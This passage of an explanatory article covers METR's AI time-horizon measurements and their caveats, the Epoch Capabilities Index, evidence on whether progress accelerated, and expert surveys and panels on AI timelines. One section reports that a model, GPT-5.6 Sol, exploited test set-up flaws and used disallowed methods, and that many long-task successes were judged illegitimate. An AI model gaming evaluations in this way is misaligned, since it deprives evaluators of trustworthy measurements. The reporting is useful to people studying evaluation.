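| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
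| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 includes the 6.9 hours predicted by the 4.3-month trend but excludes the 3.3 hours predicted by the seven-month trend, so the result counts against only the seven-month trend. Google's and OpenAI's models from the same weeks had horizons of about six hours. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on a handful of machine-learning tasks whose text is public. Without the public tasks, its horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, very close to the 4.3-month trend. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR regards the scores as legitimate and takes the drop as a sign of how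 much a few tasks can change a result.

The choice of reliability level can change which model is ahead. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon.

### How the tasks ran out

Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR therefore reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" when it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and it added a notice to its results page that measurements above that length were unreliable. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, so if a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data contain little information about where its success rate would drop to 50%.

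OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, caused a different problem because it sometimes broke the rules, by exploiting flaws in the test set-up or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

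GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a problem METR already had. Metavert reports that in a May 2026 review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. Task length and the legitimacy of the runs both matter most for the strongest models, whose results determine whether the trend is continuing.

METR has since moved towards fewer, harder tasks. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, it used five, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. On 20 November it published a new time-horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information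 that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

This agrees well with the earlier measurements. Starting from one hour in February 2025, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 40 hours in September 2026. One that doubles every 4.3 months reaches 40 hours in January 2027, and one that doubles every seven months does so in March 2028. The seven-month trend is clearly too slow to describe recent progress on this kind of task. The other two are hard to tell apart because they reach 40 hours only four months apart after 19 months of growth, and METR has changed its tasks during that time.

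### Few long tasks, and rough estimates of their length

Many critics have questioned METR's figures for how long tasks take people. In its January suite, METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. The measured times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

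Noise of this size probably makes the longest horizons too long. Suppose two tasks each take ten hours, but METR estimates 5 hours for one and 20 for the other. The second is wrongly placed in the small group of very long tasks, and a model that passes it gets credit for a 20-hour task. One of METR's corrections for this lowers the horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.

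None of this changes the growth rate much. If METR had overestimated the time people need for every task by a factor of two, every horizon would halve, but the doubling time would stay the same. Models would reach any given horizon one doubling time later, or about four months. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28–47%.

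An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, though nobody outside METR can test this. The human times for those tasks would then be too short, and recent models would be better than the chart suggests.

### How the choice of curve affects the result

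In March 2026 METR found that its software mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and reduced Opus 4.6's from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of method, reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% reliability and 2 at 80%.

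As a check, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. Opus 4.6 actually fails a few easy tasks, and the software can only fit those failures by making the whole curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore lengthen the headline 50% horizon, which is a flaw in a measure of ability.

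The logistic shape has no special justification. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs, as it would if the model were equally likely to fail in each minute of work. The two curves ranked the models in almost the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but they can differ a lot at high reliability. Under exponential decay, the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, rather than 70 minutes.

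Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Instead of assuming this, they estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI systems. Difficulty stayed close to METR's straight line for most task lengths, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Advancing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted results not used to fit it more accurately than the standard method did.

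The flat stretch is an example of Lewis's general objection that no scale of AI capability has equal units. It also affects how much weight the fastest doubling times deserve. Metavert puts frontier models at about 4 minutes in early 2024 and between 15 and 30 minutes late that year, so they crossed most of the flat stretch in 2024. Some of that year's growth was probably easier than it looked, and it contributes to METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024. But the rise from one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours a year later is entirely above 30 minutes, so the flat stretch can't explain it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

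### Tidy tasks and usable code

METR chose tasks with clear instructions that a program can score, but most paid work is messier. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often use it to imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. Its original paper found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result, not just whether it passed automatic checks.

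*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software. The projects' maintainers rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, for reasons that included poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions. If that were true at every task length, a model would have to pass the tests on every task for half of its work to be usable. Its 50% horizon for usable code would then be close to zero, even though its official horizon might be 12 hours. In practice, reviewers probably reject a smaller share of the work on short tasks, but the level of a time horizon still depends heavily on what counts as success.

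Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same argument with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate METR's 80% horizon for the best model on 1 September 2026, and got 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about 9 minutes). Part of the gap exists because the best model may belong to another company. When the same models are compared, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

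These ratios make the gap look more precisely known than it is. METR never measured the 26.7-hour figure, and the last 80% horizon in its May data was about three hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% at any task length. But the gap itself is not in doubt, because OpenAI has also said that its models do worse on work that employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

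If horizons on real work stay at a fortieth of those on METR's tasks, they will grow at the same rate but lag by about five doublings, or roughly two years. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would be a more serious problem for the trend. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether he is right, but later data on this will be worth following.

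METR's November update covers some work of this kind. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Even so, METR put the newest models "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with clearly below it a year earlier.

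### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR estimates time horizons from one set of tasks, and it has to build more once models pass nearly all of them. Epoch AI's index avoids this by combining many benchmarks, so Epoch can add new ones as models approach the maximum score on old ones. Epoch fits an S-curve to each benchmark's scores and estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together.

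The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 88% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one. If both curves have a steepness of 1, X's capability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and two below the new one's, so the new benchmark is four units harder. Model Y was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is two units above X's. The method would predict that Y scores 98% on the old benchmark. With dozens of benchmarks and many models tested on more than one of them, the method can link models released years apart.

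Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and there is no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Because the software fits all the results together, a model's score can shift slightly when other models' results are added.

The index has weaknesses that time horizons don't. A 10-point gain has no everyday meaning, and a specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field. Some benchmark results come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, although Epoch AI also uses results from its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more, which would make those models look closer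 to the frontier than they are.

The two measures show similar recent growth. METR's doubling time of 131 days means that the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, and Epoch AI's rough conversion gives the same rate for the recent rise in the index. This is a useful check on METR's small suite, although Epoch AI derived the conversion from many of the same models, and coding is prominent in both measures.

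### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI had already dated a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: the index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined score from several maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier models in each set, predicted the next six months and checked the error, then added the next model and repeated the process. Testing the curves against later results is much fairer than choosing the one that best fits the finished chart.

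For three of the four measures, the best fit was two straight lines rather than one, with separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. METR's data were already on a logarithmic scale, so this means that growth since 2023 has been faster than a single exponential. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data support a speed-up but don't establish the current rate. They also can't isolate the cause of the speed-up, because reasoning models arrived in the same few months in which developers greatly increased reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each answer.

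WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its limits on attempts and tools may explain this, since developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect.

Some newer evidence points to a second speed-up. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its main finding, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that capabilities had advanced since October 2025 at roughly twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautiously attributed most of the increase to AI doing research work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most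 informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Epoch AI's chart of the best models from all companies still showed a straight line that month. Both could be right if Anthropic began the period behind its rivals and then overtook them, but if the whole field's pace had doubled, the change should have shown up in Epoch's index.

The evidence for the 2024 speed-up is firmer, but the speed-up may not extend to all capabilities. The three measures that show it use mostly programming and maths problems with answers a program can check, and developers can use that kind of problem directly in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work without checkable answers. There is no comparable chart for such work, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's November update, expects trends there to remain hard to establish.

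## When have AI researchers expected machines to match people?

In October 2023, AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Fourteen months earlier, a similar group had put the date at 2060. But when asked about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the date at 2116, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. These dates come from a long-running series of surveys and are better evidence of how opinion has changed than of when such machines will exist.

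### The surveys

Polls asking AI experts when machines will match people go back to at least 2009. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe one from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

Since 2016 the main source has been the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace leads it at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Her team writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. The table shows the results of the first three surveys:

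| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Most of these figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It is the full report on the 2022 and 2023 surveys and appeared in a journal in October 2025.

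The fourth column, the one usually reported, is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They were also asked to consider what is feasible rather than what companies have adopted, and to assume that no major disaster interrupts scientific work.

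Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, that this is a very high bar. The definition covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. A researcher could expect AI to do most office work by 2030 and still answer 2047, because physical jobs such as wiring houses might take longer to automate. The 2047 date is therefore not a forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most mental work, though some news reports treat it as one.

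The wording has hardly changed since 2016, so the surveys can be compared with one another, but comparing them with other polls is much harder. Baobao Zhang and colleagues' 2019 follow-up, with 524 respondents, changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many other questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) therefore treats much of their data as not directly comparable. The same caution applies to Müller and Bostrom's poll, which had different questions and respondents. Its 50% date is close to the 2023 survey's, but that doesn't show that opinion returned to where it was a decade earlier.

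### How three answers per person become one date

Each respondent gives three points on a curve, for example a 10% chance of HLMI within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and has two adjustable numbers, shape and scale.

A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it usually can't match three points exactly. The simplest one, the exponential, reaches 10% at three years and 90% at 66 if it passes through 50% at 20 years, so it misses the first answer in the example by two years and the last by six. Other gamma distributions come closer, but none matches all three answers. Every gamma curve also approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI might never arrive.

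The last step is to average the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to HLMI arriving within t years, and n is the number of people. In the 2023 survey, this average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, though 2047 need not be the middle answer in the group.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Suppose three people give HLMI a 5%, a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 35%, but the median is 10%. One advantage of averaging probabilities rather than dates is that someone who expects HLMI in a thousand years lowers the average for this century about as much as someone who expects it in 500, because both give a probability near zero.

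The average also doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from disagreement among researchers or from uncertainty they share. If half the respondents were certain HLMI would arrive in 2032 and the other half were certain it would arrive in 2090, the average curve would jump to 50% in 2032 and stay there until 2090. The curve would be the same if every respondent thought the two dates equally likely. Likewise, a 10% chance by 2027 could mean that everyone gave it 10%, or that a tenth of the respondents were sure of it and the rest ruled it out.

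In its summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts wrote that individuals "disagreed a lot". Grace and colleagues found a wide range of predictions in both 2022 and 2023, and plotted a random sample of the individual curves behind the average to show it. In all three surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

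The charts can give the opposite impression because the shaded band around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. But that band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. With four times as many respondents, it would shrink by about half even if they disagreed just as much as before.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then moved 13 years earlier by October 2023. Measured from the date of each survey, the time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by about a third between 2022 and 2023, from 37 years to 24. The 50% date for full automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier over the same period.

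The difference between the two years' answers is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme values. Among people who answered in the same format, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI and once in 200 for occupations. Surveying researchers from more venues doesn't explain the difference either, because those from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

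OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation for the change in forecasts, but public debate about AI also changed in those months. Prominent researchers signed two open letters about its dangers, and governments began to discuss regulation. The survey data can't show how much of the change came from seeing better technology rather than hearing other people talk about it.

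The early part of the curve moved much less. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI came forward by only two years, from 2029 to 2027, and the dates for individual tasks moved about one year earlier on average. The largest change was in the distant part of the forecast, where researchers have little evidence to base their opinions on.

The team ran the survey again in 2024. The subtitle of its report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summarises the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". That suggests the shift towards earlier dates was not a brief reaction to ChatGPT. These answers are now two years old. They came before METR's time horizon for the best models reached one hour, in early 2025, and so before most of the recent progress in programming.

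### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, a random group of 774 respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor" instead of the main question about HLMI. They estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. As in the HLMI question, they were told to ignore adoption and to make exceptions for roles such as jury member.

An occupation is a set of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The survey gave the reverse order every time:

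| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that people may not see the two ideas as closely related, or that other differences between the questions had an effect. Only the HLMI version included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who expect wars or other disasters might therefore give later dates for occupations, but it is hard to believe that this alone adds 69 years.

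The preceding questions seem a more likely cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and predict when that would happen. This left them with a specific, difficult job in mind. "Every task" is more abstract, and it is easy to answer without thinking of the hardest task.

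If that is right, the occupation question may get more careful answers, but it could also make people focus too much on one hard case. The survey results don't show which effect is stronger, and averaging the two groups' curves would only give a 50% date between 2047 and 2116. Headlines that give 2047 leave out the occupation answers.

The gap is far smaller for early dates. In 2023, one group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and the other gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Ten years is still a large difference for two nearly identical events.

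The round numbers in the 2016 answers about occupations are another reason to think those answers were loosely held. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, gives the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation as 50, 100 and 200 years. Each number is double the last, and respondents seem more likely to have meant "a very long time" than to have calculated them.

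### Asking for a year or a probability

The survey also has two formats, which AI Impacts assigns at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, people estimate how many years until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the chance that it will happen within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

Respondents give three points on the same curve in either format, so both formats should lead to the same date. In 2023, answers in the fixed-probabilities format put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while answers in the fixed-years format put a 50% chance 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years format also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022.

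One possible reason is that people choose cautious-sounding probabilities without working out what they imply. Someone might give HLMI a 15% chance within ten years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 50, which implies a 50% chance within about 40 years. If asked directly when the chance would reach 50%, the same person might well have said 20 years.

So the choice of format moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which opinion shifted between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still real. Both surveys combined the two formats, so their results can be compared even if the formats bias the answers, provided the bias stayed the same. Even the later of the two 2023 results was sooner than the combined result for 2022 (34 years compared with 37).

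The survey also allows a third estimate, based on past progress. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If a researcher has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance in that time, the remaining two thirds will take another 20 years at the same pace. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly and far below the 93 years they gave for occupations.

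This agreement only mildly supports the earlier date. The calculation covers one area of AI for each respondent, not every human task, and HLMI would arrive only when the last area reached human level. It also assumes a steady pace, although 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said the first half.

Small changes in wording move the group's answer by decades, so few researchers can have a settled date in mind. Most of them probably work one out when they see the question, and the result depends on what the question brings to mind. Their answers still contain some information, because the formats differ in a consistent direction, the regional difference recurs in every survey, and opinion moved earlier on both tasks and occupations after 2022. But the same researchers, with the same knowledge, also produced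 2040, 2057 and 2116, which matters to anyone using 2047 as a planning date.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part, which is a problem if their views differ from the participants'. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers would presumably give earlier dates.

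Grace answered this and other criticisms in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She argues that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but it also found that rates fall as mailings get larger. Its results would predict about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers, similar in size, had a response rate of 4%. To attract people with no special interest in the subject, AI Impacts pays respondents about $50, sends many reminders and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

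A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so the team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner. If they had responded at the normal rate, the average date would have been slightly earlier. This bias is the opposite of the one critics worry about, but the comparison doesn't measure optimism within each group.

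Much of the criticism concerns a different result, the median 5% chance that respondents gave to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Critics suspect that people who worry about AI are keener to take part in the survey. Grace agrees that this is probably true but argues that they are too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought little or very little about these effects gave the same median of 5%. This is a good defence of the risk figure, but it does not test whether people with a strong interest in the subject make the dates earlier.

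The 2024 survey included a link for people to explain why they declined to take part. Tens of thousands of invitations went out, but only 12 people used the link. Two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected such research to cause, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how common this motive is.

### Leading questions

Some critics think the survey steers people towards worrying about extinction, and that those who disapprove give up partway through. The completion figures make the second claim unlikely. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. About 15% of people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction did not come up until the third. Half of the respondents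 also answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

Grace's team tested the wording of its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and it keeps several versions of important questions to measure how much the wording matters. This is a strength of the design, and it is why the public can see how large the framing effects are. But when two versions lead to dates 69 years apart, the team has no basis for preferring one of them.

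The invitation's links to earlier surveys may also have influenced the dates, a possibility the reply doesn't address. AI Impacts points out that the linked pages do not emphasise extinction, and that the summary of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones. Anyone who followed that link would have seen other researchers' dates before giving their own. Probably few people did, but those who did may have stayed close to the earlier numbers, which would make opinion look more stable than it was.

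### Little practice at forecasting

Being able to build AI systems doesn't necessarily make researchers good at predicting AI progress. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of non-technical factors that affect progress. Most respondents have probably never had a long list of predictions scored, so they have had little chance to check their calibration.

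One experiment suggests that this could matter a lot for small probabilities. People first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated extinction risk as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than under the usual wording. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, nobody has reproduced this result, and that a person who means one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The rounding argument is persuasive for the extinction question, but less clearly so for the early part of the timeline, where a careless 10% for the next few years has a large effect on the fitted curve.

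Her broader defence is that governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She regards the forecasts as only rough estimates. In her view, the individual predictions vary so much that most of them must be far wrong, although the average could still be good.

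Averaging forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors that everyone shares. The 13-year shift suggests that many researchers were wrong, or at least changed their minds, in the same direction. The long-range dates also won't get a real test soon, because the 2023 average gave a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by the end of 2027.

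## How do repeated panels track the spread of expert opinion?

A panel questions the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see who changed their mind and by how much. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the first continuous panel of AI experts, has surveyed its members about once a month since June 2025. By spring 2026, members expected AI to have slightly more impact than they had expected nine months earlier, but this small average change combined large moves in both directions. Their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

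### What a second answer adds

Suppose a survey of 300 researchers gives a median forecast of 2050, and a survey of 300 other researchers a year later gives 2045. Opinion may have changed, or the second survey may have reached more people who already expected an earlier date. Even if opinion did change, the two medians don't show whether everyone moved their forecasts a little earlier, or many people moved theirs much earlier while almost as many moved theirs later.

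A panel can distinguish these cases. It also lets researchers score members on short-term questions and check whether the most accurate ones have different views about the distant future. This comparison would help with forecasts of dates decades away only if skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

The main weakness of a panel is that people leave. The number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and by another 4% between the second and the third. If the people who leave have different views from those who stay, the average changes even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the answers of people who took both surveys, but the result then describes only those who stayed.

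### Who sits on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and plans to continue it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three waves. The 339 experts were 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published technical papers, whereas the institute sought people policymakers would be most likely to consult.

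Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency.

Each wave has five or six questions, with background data and rules for deciding the outcome. Members also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year. All groups can win prizes for accuracy, based on scoring rules from the same family as the Brier score.

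The public usually expected less progress than the experts did. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. The public expected significantly less progress on 71% of them and significantly more on 21%. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. But the two groups' forecasts overlap a lot. If you pick one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert predicts faster progress only 16 percentage points more often than slower progress.

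Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, though they expected slightly less progress. Differences between the four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant, and most of the disagreement was within each profession. This is surprising, since economists have a reputation for doubting rapid progress and people at AI companies for expecting it.

Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's main recruitment lists completed a survey, though some participants joined in other ways, such as through recommendations. Of the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources where they do the most good, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, and the main results hardly changed.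 Reweighting corrects for having too few lab employees, but not for any difference between the lab employees who accepted and those who declined.

### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

AI Impacts' average curve can't show whether researchers disagree with one another or are all equally unsure. Murphy and colleagues separate the two. For many questions, members give a middle estimate, a low one with a 25% chance that the true value is below it, and a high one with a 25% chance that it is above. The researchers fit a probability curve to each person's three numbers and average the curves. The variance of the result, a standard measure of spread, then has two parts:

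$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Here μᵢ is the average of expert i's curve, σᵢ² is its variance, and μ̄ is the average for the whole group. The first term measures the experts' own uncertainty and the second measures their disagreement.

Two invented experts, Carla and Dev, forecast what share of working hours AI will assist with. Carla thinks 10% and 30% are equally likely, and Dev thinks 30% and 50% are. Each expert's two possibilities are ten points from that expert's average, so each forecast has a variance of 100. The experts' averages, 20% and 40%, are each ten points from the joint average of 30%, which adds 100. The combined forecast has a variance of 200, half from the experts' uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

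If Carla were certain of 20% and Dev of 40%, the total would be 100, all of it from disagreement. If both thought 16% and 44% equally likely, the total would again be close to 200, but none of it would come from disagreement. More evidence might still narrow their ranges.

LEAP's real results are close to the half-and-half case. Across all questions where members gave ranges, 49% of the variance came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. Since the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a typical expert's spread is only about 70% as wide as the whole panel's. Anyone who consults a single expert will therefore see too narrow a range, even if that expert is open about being unsure.

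The balance between individual uncertainty and disagreement varies between questions. For working hours assisted by AI, the panel's standard deviation rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the share of variance due to individual uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Experts were less certain about 2030 than about 2025, but their disagreement grew faster than their uncertainty. For the share of new drug sales from drugs discovered with AI, individual uncertainty's share of the variance instead rose, from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040.

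An even split also suggests that the experts are too confident. If their ranges were the right width and their errors were unrelated, disagreement would be about as large as individual uncertainty. But experts read the same papers and use the same models, so they probably share some errors, which push everyone's estimates the same way and don't add to disagreement. Disagreement should then be smaller than individual uncertainty, unless the experts' ranges are too narrow.

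(The averaged curve is a description of opinion, not necessarily the best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a badly calibrated one.)

### Changes between mid-2025 and spring 2026

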